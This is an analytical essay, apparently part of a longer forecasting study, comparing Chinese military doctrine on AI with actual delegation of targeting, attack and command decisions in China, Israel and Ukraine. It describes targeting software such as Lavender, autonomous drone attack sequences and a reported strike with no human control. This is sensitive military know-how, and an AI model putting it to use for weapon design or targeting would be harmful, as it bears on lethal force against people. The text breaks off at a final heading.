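Many Chinese theorists treat the progression from mechanized to informatized to intelligentized warfare as a law of history. Li Minghai of China's National Defence University argues that a society's way of fighting follows from its way of producing, so farming societies fought with spears and industrial ones with tanks. Soviet theorists described military revolutions in a similar way. Such a law predicts the direction of change but not its timing. In 2020 the defence ministry said that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made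 significant progress in informatization, so the third stage was still mostly to come. The Communist Party's official timetable calls for the armed forces to basically complete their modernisation by 2035 and become "world-class" by mid-century, but it does not tie either date to a level of delegation to AI.

Theorists also disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a new kind of war or the most advanced form of informatized warfare. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces the disagreement to different expectations of AI. Those who think AI will soon match or surpass human intelligence expect a break with the past, while those who think it will remain an assistant expect continuity. An army that expected continuity would mostly buy decision-support systems, but one that expected a break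 might reorganise itself around machines that act alone.

### From a speech to a textbook

The 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, and the government's 2015 defence white paper both forecast informatized war. Xi Jinping, who leads the Party and commands the armed forces as chairman of the Central Military Commission, told the Party congress on 18 October 2017 that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The next white paper, in July 2019, described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon".

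In 2020 the National Defence University published its own *Science of Military Strategy*, which describes intelligentized warfare as the main pattern of future conflict. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls this a decisive doctrinal turn. According to Mayer, the textbook says commanders need flexibility but presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions under the Party's absolute leadership. This puts command at about level 2. Mayer's paper is only a few pages long, and its claim that the PLA works under few ethical restrictions looks too strong, because Pollpeter and Kerrigan found Chinese writers worrying that autonomous weapons would kill civilians, make soldiers numb to killing and leave nobody responsible.

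PLA officers were learning the term "intelligentization" before the PLA had agreed on its meaning. Bassler and Noon reported in September 2021, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, that the PLA had no official definition of it and no formal plan. Pollpeter and Kerrigan reached a similar conclusion a month later and thought the PLA would have to settle the basics before it could develop a doctrine for using AI.

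Chinese texts also need to be ranked differently from American ones. Speeches usually carry the least weight, but Xi's 2017 sentence set the agenda for what followed, which is why Pollpeter and Kerrigan began their survey from the date of the speech. The binding texts are mostly secret, including the outline for joint operations that took effect in November 2020, but textbooks at least show what officers study.

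The authority of official newspapers is harder to judge. Lim points out that nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without authorisation. But the paper has printed authors who contradict each other about human command, so authorisation shows that an opinion is acceptable, not that the PLA has adopted it. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College (CMSI 2024) regards the navy's journal, *People's Navy*, as authoritative too, and has translated articles from it that explain intelligent warfare to sailors. Individual theorists, including one read by Bassler and Noon who expected *Star Wars* to "become a reality", carry the least weight.

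### Should the machine decide?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, about two-thirds of them in *PLA Daily*. Most of the writers wanted people to stay in command of autonomous systems, with tight control at the strategic level and looser control in individual battles. They argued that people have to design and manage the machines, that war is a conflict between people, and that software lacks creativity. Some cited the Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. One wrote that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

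A minority expected machines to take over because war would become too fast and complicated for the human brain. One of them, Li Minghai, saw the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol as a sign that AI would eventually take people "out of the loop".

Iida found that many writers expected "human-machine joint decision making" to become the normal method of command. Today's command systems are external tools that collect and pass on information. These writers imagined a "command brain" that would extend the commander's own, with the machine processing the data and the human making the judgments that need some artistry. They had not agreed on a name for this arrangement or on who would make the final decision.

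The most detailed plan Iida describes comes from an April 2019 *PLA Daily* article by Yuan Yun of the Academy of Military Science and two co-authors. They divided the work by level of war, and the last column converts their proposals to the five-level scale.

| Level of war | What AI would do | What people would keep | Rough level of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Command air, missile and network defence, including choosing targets and permitting attacks | Politically sensitive cases, special objectives, complicated surroundings | 4 or 5 |
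| Campaign | Take over part of the planning, tasking, target selection and sharing out of resources | The rest | 2 or 3 |
| Strategic | Assist | When to start and stop fighting, and control of weapons that could kill on a large scale | 1 or 2 |

The plan is less radical than it looks, because the US Navy has let machines shoot down missiles for decades and the plan leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. Iida's study and CNA's cite several of the same articles, including Li Minghai's, so treating them as independent surveys would count some authors twice.

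Later writers have gone further. In January 2025 Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described a method of attack that borrows its name from the way delivery and ride-hailing apps hand out jobs. Wang and colleagues translate the key passage. It would work like this:

1. Commanders publish a live list of targets instead of assigning a weapon to each target beforehand.
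2. Software compares the available weapons and the damage each would probably do.
3. The software assigns the strikes.
4. It connects the chosen units and completes the attack "autonomously".

Gao and Chen call the software a decision-support system, which normally means level 2. If it really assigns and completes attacks without anyone's approval, it is level 4 or 5 for targeting. A Chinese text on air warfare, published in English translation in early 2026, also predicts that AI will run clusters of unmanned weapons.

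Yet on New Year's Eve 2024, about three weeks before it published Gao and Chen, *PLA Daily* argued that AI must not replace commanders. This is the newspaper's usual position. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases that left the final decision to a human commander. He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

The paper repeated the promise more often mainly because it published more on the subject. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years. Lim's keyword method also can't distinguish sincere arguments from stock phrases. But his figures do show that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the official line.

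This range of opinion makes forecasting difficult because, whatever level of delegation China's fielded systems eventually have, an analyst will be able to find an earlier article that describes it. Such an article therefore provides almost no evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A fair test has to use a text chosen before the outcome is known, and the best candidates are the official position that commanders make the decisions and the 2020 textbook.

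### Reasons to hand over more

PLA leaders have complained for years about the "five incapables," tasks that many commanders reportedly struggle with: judging a situation, understanding their superiors' intent, making operational decisions, deploying forces and dealing with surprises. Software could in theory help with all five. Inexperience is a related worry. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, better simulations would both train forces that have never fought and supply data for an eventual command brain.

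Speed is another reason to delegate decisions to AI. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, found that the PLA expects future war to place growing demands on human decision-makers. In November 2026, writers in *PLA Daily* argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). China could let junior officers decide more, though the American analysts DroneXL quotes doubt the Party will allow it, or it could let software decide more.

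Many Western specialists believe that China's leadership wants AI because it doesn't trust its officers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) write in *China's Military AI Wish List* that this distrust makes decision-support systems especially important to the PLA. PLA authors hardly ever make this argument in print. None of the 52 articles in the CNA survey proposed using AI to make up for the five incapables, and Lim found almost no support for the idea in *PLA Daily*. This proves little, because an officer could hardly suggest in the official newspaper that software should replace his superiors. Still, the motive remains an inference by outsiders.

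Xi's purges have strengthened that inference. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were now gone. Lim argues that Xi removed these men because he distrusts human commanders and hopes machines can make up for the loss, which would be a strong motive for delegation. This account is plausible, but Lim says the reasons for the removals remain uncertain.

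### Reasons to hold back

The Party insists on controlling the armed forces, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that plans an operation by itself. The newspaper rarely makes this argument. Articles in Lim's corpus defend human command in terms of battle and responsibility more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. The usual argument is that software can't bear responsibility for a war. This argument also protects professional officers' jobs, and a leader who doesn't trust those officers may not be bound by it.

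Poor data is a more practical obstacle. According to Wang and colleagues, PLA researchers say they have too few real recordings of air combat and the undersea environment, and propose using simulated data and algorithms that can learn from small samples. The PLA has not fought for decades, so it can't easily get better data.

Some of the data may also be false. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "fabricated training results". Officers who have seen their superiors purged have reason to report good news, and software trained on their reports will learn the exaggerations. Lim found well over a hundred *PLA Daily* articles that discussed both AI and data quality, but none that connected bad data to the purges.

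Lim argues that systems that learn from sensors, such as software that recognises ships in satellite pictures, are much less exposed to false reporting than systems that rely on readiness reports, personnel files and supply records. If he is right, China should make faster progress with attack and targeting than with command. Russia shows the same pattern, though for other reasons.

Chinese officers also distrust the software. Wang and colleagues found warnings about AI models that invent facts, enemies who feed the models fake signals and maps, hidden back doors in the code, and "information cocoons", in which commanders stop looking beyond what the system shows them. Professors at the army's engineering university worried that an enemy could attack the computing centres and power plants. American officers have many of the same worries and still use such tools on a large scale, so these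 doubts may slow China down without determining how far it delegates decisions to AI.

### What the PLA is buying

Purchasing records show what the PLA is prepared to pay for. Probasco and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Another CSET study drew on 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts that the PLA and its partners awarded in the same two years.

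In several requests, the PLA sought software to support commanders. One was for large AI models that could work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Another was for software to help operational commanders plan a response to major international events. Others were for automatic translation of English and Ukrainian documents and for software that writes weekly and monthly intelligence reports. Some of the language models the PLA wanted to use came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All of these requests were for staff tools at level 1 or 2.

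Most targeting requests concerned finding, locating and tracking objects, especially ships and submarines, and very few went beyond those steps, so they were mostly at level 1. One request was instead for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). Controlling that many aircraft requires a lot of automation, but the request does not establish who would choose their targets.

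Most contracts were small and had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. The CSET team could not determine whether any of the products worked or reached units. They found no requests for major weapons and had no access to classified documents, where a decision to let a weapon act alone would probably be recorded. The requests have since gone offline, so other researchers can't easily check the work.

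The timing is consistent with doctrine coming first. Xi spoke in 2017, the textbook followed in 2020, and the requests date from 2023 and 2024. But the United States had started Project Maven in 2017, and the PLA might have ordered much the same software without the doctrine, just from watching the Americans. Wang and colleagues note that the PLA's interests in AI do not differ markedly from those of other countries. *PLA Daily* has also been reacting to foreign wars. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that a 2026 commentary in the newspaper called the war against Iran a turning point for AI in combat and urged the PLA to move faster.

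### What the PLA has tested and fielded

The best evidence of everyday AI use is in supply, where army, navy and air force units in several regions have reported using it to manage warehouses. This use matters for mobilisation but involves no decisions about attack, targeting or command.

For the rest, most of the evidence is official publicity:

| Use | Latest public evidence | Status | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
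| Drones that find targets for missiles | In August 2026 state media said drones had become a new source of target information for the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles | Probably fielded | 1 for targeting |
| Drones flying with crewed aircraft | Footage of the GJ-11 drone alongside the J-20 fighter | Shown | Unknown |
| Drone swarms | A test in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, and a complete swarm system on television | Tested and shown | Unknown |
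| Software that proposes targets or plans | Purchase requests of 2023 and 2024 | Ordered, adoption unknown | 2 |
| AI as a commander | A simulated commander in laboratory war games | Tested in simulation | 5 for command, inside the game only |
| One automated system from sensor to strike | Articles such as Gao and Chen's | Written about | 4 or 5 for targeting |

The Rocket Force claim comes from the Japanese edition of *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. It describes drones as a new way to get target information, which leaves the choice of target with people. In June, a *PLA Daily* article still presented unmanned forces as something to build through changes in technology, theory, organisation and thinking.

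The swarms seem closest to the intelligentized warfare described in the textbooks. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had one person controlling more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided up tasks such as reconnaissance. Dividing up such tasks does not mean that the drones choose what to destroy. In March state television showed the full operation of Atlas, a system made up of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle.

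China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, claimed in September that the country was moving from small demonstrations of drone swarms to systematic deployment, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang Rui, 2026). The article also warns that a swarm can look impressive without being effective in combat. The warning is more persuasive than the claim, since the company has reason to advertise.

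In 2024, researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College described a simulated AI commander that took the top role in large computer war games, but they kept it in the laboratory. War games let researchers test a machine with full authority without real forces having to follow its orders, so the experiment gives little reason to expect such a machine in a real headquarters.

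Wang and colleagues looked for signs that the PLA had put its ideas into use. The publications they reviewed, which ran to July 2025, contained only conceptual discussion of faster decisions and cooperation among machines, with no concrete applications. The swarm demonstrations of 2026 have since weakened the finding about cooperation, but nothing comparable has appeared for decision-making. The RAND team left open whether PLA academic research is a reliable early sign of what the PLA will field.

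### Distrust of people or love of control?

Robert Work predicted that authoritarian states would delegate more decisions to machines because they distrust their people. The opposite prediction is that a ruler who fears losing control will keep machines at level 2 or 3. Comparing China with the United States tests these predictions better than comparing Russia with the United States, because China and the United States are closer in technology and neither is fighting a war like Russia's, where jamming forces engineers to design around it.

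So far the comparison does not support Work's claim. In targeting, the United States used level 2 software on a huge scale against Iran in early 2026, and there is no public evidence that ordinary Chinese units do the same. In attack, neither country has a publicly confirmed offensive weapon at level 5. In command, both are mostly at level 1 with level 2 tools on order. The targeting gap could easily have another cause, since American forces had a war to use their software in and Chinese forces did not, and China is also more secretive.

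The control version fits the Chinese texts better, since the newspaper has repeatedly published promises that a commander will decide. But the purges show the sort of distrust that Work had in mind, and Xi may not feel bound by what his officers publish.

A third possibility is that both motives operate at once. Mayer suggests that AI could tighten Party control by letting senior leaders monitor operations in detail. Software that gives a general in Beijing a live picture of every battalion, with a recommended order for each, would shift decisions from junior officers to the general rather than to a machine. This software would be level 2 on the five-level scale, the same as a tool that helps a captain make his own decisions, even though it would reduce the captain's authority.

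Analysts could tell these outcomes apart by watching who gets the software's advice and what a weapon does when it loses contact with headquarters. If the recommendations mostly go to senior staffs, and drones turn back when the link breaks, the evidence favors the control version. If drones carry on and choose targets, that would support Work's version, though jamming could also explain it, as it could in Russia.

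### Case record

- Date of the text: October 2017 for Xi's call, July 2019 for the white paper, and 2020 for the *Science of Military Strategy*.
- Level it implied: about level 2 for command, with the final decision left to people. No public official text fixes a level for attack or targeting, where individual authors range up to level 5. For nuclear release, Yuan's plan keeps people in charge, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
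- Date and level of what the state fielded: for targeting, probably level 1, with drones finding targets for missiles by August 2026. Level 2 software was on order from 2023, and nobody outside China knows how much of it units use. For attack, swarms were at the stage of tests and demonstrations in 2026, with no public evidence of who or what selects their targets. For command, nothing above level 1 is publicly confirmed in ordinary units.
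- Verdict: not yet possible for attack, targeting or command. The PLA's own date for basically completing its modernisation is 2035. If ordinary headquarters use level 2 software by then and commanders still decide, the 2020 textbook will have been a hit. If software issues orders without approval, it will have been a miss, even though some individual authors will turn out to have been right.
- Best rival explanation: imitation of the United States, together with a strong civilian AI and drone industry. An analyst who ignored Chinese doctrine, and assumed that the PLA would order whatever American forces had recently found useful, would have predicted most of the purchase requests of 2023 and 2024.

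## Ukraine and Israel: did practice come before doctrine?

Chinese writing about military AI describes far more than outsiders can see in the field, so an analyst who relies on doctrine could overestimate how much China uses it. The analyst could also miss systems that are in use but not described in any manual. This should be most likely in Israel and Ukraine, where forces fight often and engineers work close to the units that use their products.

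### Lebanon, 1982

In the summer of 1982 Syria moved anti-aircraft missiles into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon, which threatened Israel's control of the air. Adamsky's *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs* describes Israel's response. Israel used uncrewed aircraft and an airborne radar to watch the valley continuously, and combined their data into one live picture. It jammed Syrian communications and fired missiles that home in on radar signals. Its air force destroyed 19 missile batteries in two hours and shot down more than 20 fighters in the next few hours, without losing an aircraft. Adamsky writes that, in Soviet terms, the air force had operated as a gigantic reconnaissance-strike complex. The Soviet army held the main trial of its own complexes a year later.

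No Israeli doctrine had described such a battle. Saadia Amiel, scientific adviser to the defence minister, came closest in the late 1970s, when he argued that Israel should defend itself with precision weapons, fast intelligence and better command systems instead of armoured offensives. The defence establishment rejected this, partly because Arab governments would conclude from a defensive doctrine that Israel did not mean to invade.

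Victory did not change the doctrine either. The generals attributed it to good technology and clever improvisation, and the wider war in Lebanon led them to favour quantity. In 1987 a parliamentary committee recommended gradually moving money from tanks to precision weapons. Defence Minister Yitzhak Rabin bought the weapons but did not change the army's structure or concept of operations.

The theory came from a small institute that the General Staff approved in 1994. Its founders studied Soviet operational theory and American manuals, and from 1997 they met regularly with Andrew Marshall's office at the Pentagon. The chief of staff approved the resulting concept of operations in April 2006, 24 years after the Bekaa battle. The concept prioritized precise fire from a distance, mostly from the air, over capturing territory. By then Israeli units in the West Bank and Gaza had already cut the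 time between finding and hitting a target to minutes or seconds, so practice had again come before doctrine.

When Israel went to war in Lebanon that summer, few officers had absorbed the new concept. The institute had borrowed the concept's vocabulary from architecture and postmodern philosophy, and critics complained that tactical commanders could not work out what their orders meant. Adamsky thinks blaming the concept for the army's poor performance is too simple, because the army never really applied it. A foreign analyst who used the document in May to predict how Israel would fight in July would have been badly wrong.

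Crosbie (2010) gives a different version in *Dima Adamsky, The Culture of Military Innovation*, a review of the book that contains this account. He writes that the Israelis had studied Soviet journals before 1982 and combined Soviet principles with American technology. Adamsky's own chapter contradicts this, describing 1973 to 1991 as an "unconscious" revolution and placing the serious study of Soviet theory in the 1990s.

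Adamsky attributes Israel's practice-first sequence to national culture, but another reviewer, Farley, in *Sunday Book Review*, doubts that such a theory could predict adoption in addition to explaining it afterwards. This matters for forecasting, because it is easy to say that "Israelis act first and theorise later" once the dates are known.

The Bekaa battle is also weaker evidence about delegation than it looks, because Israel handed few decisions to machines. The machines collected and combined information, which is level 1 for targeting on the five-level scale, and people planned the attack. Israel had still adopted a new way of fighting without a written doctrine.

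### Software that proposed targets in Gaza

Israel delegated more in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most of what the public knows comes from the reporter Yuval Abraham, who wrote two long investigations for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, in November 2023 and April 2024. They describe two main programs. The Gospel proposed buildings to strike, and Lavender proposed people. According to the six intelligence officers whom Abraham interviewed for the second article, targeting with Lavender worked roughly like this:

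1. The software learned what known militants looked like in surveillance data, such as whom they contacted and how often they changed phones.
2. It compared almost everyone in Gaza with that pattern and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.
3. Commanders set the score above which a person counted as a suspected militant. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people.
4. An officer checked each name before a strike. Some officers said that this took about 20 seconds and mostly served to confirm that the target was a man.
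5. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes, where aircraft then bombed them.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The officers also said that a manual check of several hundred names had found the software right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Commanders had reportedly set in advance how many civilian deaths they would accept for each junior militant, up to 15 or 20, which left the checking officer even less to decide.

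The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

Both accounts describe a program that brings together intelligence on individuals and a human who makes the final decision. They differ on whether the program produced the list and how carefully anyone checked it. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has examined the software or its logs, but several officers gave matching details about their own work. Research on automation bias would also predict the hasty checking they described. Formally, the program was at level 2 for targeting, the same as American software in the 2026 war on Iran. If the officers are right, it was nearer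 level 3, because the human did little except approve.

*What happens when war gets automated?*, an essay from the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, states that AI let Israel identify and strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, made a similar comparison in a newspaper interview in the summer of 2023. He said that intelligence staff used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in one day. That is 730 times the earlier rate. But these were proposed targets, and he said the military attacked about half of them. The earlier rate is also a low baseline because it reflects peacetime staff work.

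Kochavi's interview shows that the Israeli military already had software that proposed targets during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, more than two years before the war in which the software became notorious. He also told the public about it months before that war.

An Israeli book, *The Human-Machine Team*, also set out the idea. It appeared in 2021 under the name Brigadier General Y.S., whom the press later identified as Yossi Sariel, the head of the signals intelligence unit 8200. He argued that people are the bottleneck in producing targets and that machines should do much more of the work. The book was not doctrine, and it came out in the same year as the fighting Kochavi described. An analyst who found it would have learned a lot about level 2 targeting, but only at about the time Israel was already practising it.

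### How a drone finishes an attack by itself

In Ukraine the delegation concerns attack, and its usual form is terminal autonomy. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. As with Russian drones, jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact, and terminal autonomy covers that gap:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand.
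2. The software highlights objects that it recognises in the video, or the pilot puts a marker on one.
3. The pilot confirms the target, and the software locks onto it.
4. Jamming cuts the link.
5. The software keeps the target in the camera's view and steers the drone into it.

In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian report on how jamming is driving the move to AI drones, Valle (2026) found in June that Ukrainian pilots were still flying the drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight. A person has chosen the target, so this is level 3 for attack.

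Interceptor drones, which ram other drones in the air, use the same method. Censor.net's *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes one that can lock on from up to two kilometres away in good weather. The operator checks the target and presses a button marked "Intercept". The drone then flies itself to the target, though the pilot can still control its thrust or blow it up. The pilot can therefore veto the attack after lock-on, but not if the enemy jams the link, so humans have less control in the conditions for which engineers designed the software.

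Jamming does not force anyone to use AI, however, because a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, and its pilot keeps full control throughout the flight. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former head of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had scaled up this simpler solution and that it worked far better than AI-based targeting. A Ukrainian drone operator told the same outlet that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on moving vehicles.

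Software has since improved, and cable adds weight, can snag, and is hard to unroll behind a drone that flies 200 kilometres. The pressure from jamming to delegate is therefore strongest at long range. The dates only partly fit this. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, even though cable was a more practical alternative at short range. Cheap software probably explains that order.

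### Numbers, hit rates and costs

Seven Ukrainian companies built about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were building 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. That is a 900-fold rise, not the 900 percent the Centre reports. Most of these drones have a pilot and no AI.

The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone, is a better measure of delegation because every one carries AI guidance. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of them in three months, or about 110 a day, a defence source confirmed on 2 September 2026 to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, puts the price of medium-range drones like the Hornet in the thousands of dollars and counts 130 strikes by them on Russian supply vehicles in May. Dividing the strikes by the launches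 would not give a hit rate, because analysts can count only the strikes they see and the drones also attack other targets.

Rozouvan credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", while RSIS says it homes in semi-autonomously. The first description could put it at level 5 and the second at level 3.

Kirichenko (2025) writes that AI raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article in the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that AI-assisted interceptor drones have a success rate of up to 95 percent and account for nearly 30 percent of all aerial kills. These rates depend on the weather, the target and the amount of jamming, and units and manufacturers have reason to publicise their best results.

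The software would be worth buying even if the gains were smaller. One Ukrainian guidance module costs about $50. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone costs $500 and hits 40 percent of the time, so that each hit costs $1,250. If adding the module doubles the hit rate, the cost per hit falls to about $690. Founders Pledge puts the cost of killing one Russian soldier with Ukrainian drones at around $1,000, with or without AI. When a $50 module saves that much per hit, commanders have little reason to wait for doctrine before using it.

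### Reports of drones that choose for themselves

The boldest claim about Ukraine comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He told *New Scientist* that in a single test in mid-2024, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to an operator, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked whatever they found. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the story became public only on 10 June 2026 and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

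UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. He works in the industry that sells these drones. Better evidence may never appear, because a drone without a video link leaves almost no record. His account is still plausible, because the parts existed and *New Scientist* had reported a similar claim in October 2023, from the Ukrainian company Saker, about small-scale attacks.

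Newer drones can choose and strike targets without a pilot, whether or not their crews use them that way. In March 2026, soldiers from the Khartiia brigade described the Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (Найдьонова, 2026) reports that it can pick out a target from a stored library, lock onto it and strike, with or without a pilot. If a crew lets it choose the target and strike without a pilot, that is level 5.

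General surveys point to less delegation. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI took over single functions, such as navigating the last stretch to a target, and typically did not find, select and attack a target by itself. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described AI in Ukrainian systems as mainly human-in-the-loop. Overall, the evidence supports level 3 in ordinary units and level 5 in a few trials or isolated attacks.

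### When the rules came

| Date | Text or institution | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | | Drones spread through the army |
| 1 January 2024 | Doctrine on the use of unmanned systems | Pilots fly most drones by hand |
| February 2024 | President Zelensky announces a separate drone branch | |
| Mid-2024 | | Alleged test without human control |
| 16 September 2024 | Zelensky signs the law creating the Unmanned Systems Forces | |
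| 2025 | | AI guidance spreads on FPV drones |
| Early 2026 | Legal guidelines on unmanned and autonomous systems | AI guidance spreads to medium-range drones |

Ukraine passed the law creating its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024 (Kyiv Independent, *Zelensky signs law establishing Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces*), well after its soldiers had made drones central to the war but before AI guidance reached ordinary units. An analyst who read the announcement as a sign of more drones would have been right, but more than a year after the increase began.

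Ukraine's January 2024 doctrine is harder to score. It defines an unmanned system as one that can work "autonomously, remotely, or in accordance with a pre-set plan of actions", so it mentioned autonomy a year before terminal autonomy became common. But the definition covers both a drone that flies home alone and one that picks a target, and it sets no level of autonomy for attacks.

That definition appears in Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a set of guidelines whose four authors include two lawyers from the command of the Unmanned Systems Forces. The guidelines acknowledge that the armed forces lack clear regulations for these systems. They would require "meaningful human control" over the choice of target and the moment of attack. An autonomous system that loses its link should return to base, shut down or neutralise itself.

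A drone with terminal autonomy does the reverse, continuing its attack when the link is lost. Such a drone may fall outside the guidelines' definition of an autonomous system, because a person picked the target. But the guidelines also recommend that crews watch the target throughout and call off the attack if civilians appear, which no crew can do without a video feed. The guidelines are only recommendations, and they came after the practice they conflict with.

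According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stage of interception. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the rule is an internal instruction rather than a published policy. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of interception, which can't be right, because manufacturers openly sell interceptors that use AI at that stage.

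Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that an operator who disagrees with the software and turns out to be right gains nothing. His point applies better to Gaza, where the software proposed the names, than to an FPV pilot who finds the target before the software locks on.

Ukrainian officials' statements about AI in command go beyond current practice. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI research centre, says that AI helps plan operations and could soon support a single system for overseeing combat, according to Kiprinform's *Ukraine says AI is reshaping warfare and could define battlefield advantage* (2026). Zelensky has gone further, warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, Kakissis reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

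### Did a broader doctrine point the way?

One could argue that doctrine can predict how far a state delegates decisions to AI even if it never mentions AI. ICDS's *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a brief from an Estonian think tank, argues that Ukraine adopted an "asymmetric" doctrine of better technology and faster innovation because it can't match Russia's numbers. On this argument, a state that wants to act quickly and save its soldiers' lives will eventually let software do more of the fighting.

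This is a fair description of Ukrainian motives, but it is too broad to predict delegation to AI. It fits terminal autonomy, but it would have fitted fibre-optic drones, longer-range artillery or more pilots equally well. Nearly every army claims to value speed and its soldiers' lives, including armies that have delegated very little.

Russia has more soldiers than Ukraine and sends barely trained ones to the front, yet it was mass-producing attack drones with terminal autonomy by about 2024, slightly before Ukraine used the technology at scale. The two armies approach manpower in opposite ways, but they reached the same level of delegation at nearly the same time because each was jamming the other, so an analyst could have predicted both outcomes from the jamming alone.

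The reply is stronger for Israel. The 2006 concept centred Israeli warfare on winning by destroying targets from a distance. This requires a constant supply of targets, and software that proposes them is a natural way to meet that need. But the concept also included a promise to keep collateral damage to a minimum, and it did not indicate how little time people might spend on each decision. It would have justified modestly raising the forecast of level 2 software, but not the forecast of 20-second approvals.

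### Case records

Israel, 1982–2024:

- Date of the text: April 2006 for precision warfare. For targeting software, no known public doctrine, with the 2021 book as the nearest text.
- Level it implied: the 2006 concept fixed none. The book implied level 2 for targeting.
- Date and level of what the state fielded: level 1 for targeting in 1982. Software that proposed targets by May 2021, at level 2, and on a huge scale from October 2023, when by the officers' account it was close to level 3.
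- Verdict: late for precision warfare. No prior text for targeting software, although secret doctrine may have existed.
- Best rival explanation: for 1982, the losses of the 1973 war and the Syrian missiles. For Gaza, more surveillance data than people could read, and the demand for targets after 7 October. Kochavi's interview would have told an analyst more than any concept.

Ukraine, 2022–2026:

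- Date of the text: January 2024 for the drone doctrine, and early 2026 for the guidelines on autonomous systems.
- Level it implied: none in the doctrine's definition. No higher than level 3 for attack in the guidelines and the ministry's rule.
- Date and level of what the state fielded: level 3 for attack, on a large scale from 2025. Level 5 in one unconfirmed test in mid-2024 and possibly in some later attacks. For command, planning aids at about level 2 by June 2026.
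- Verdict: late for drones in general. No prior text for terminal autonomy, since the doctrine mentioned autonomy without taking a position on attack. Zelensky's warning about command is not yet due.
- Best rival explanation: jamming, helped by guidance modules that cost about as much as a restaurant meal.

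## Other indicators: threat, money, institutions, diplomacy and forecasters

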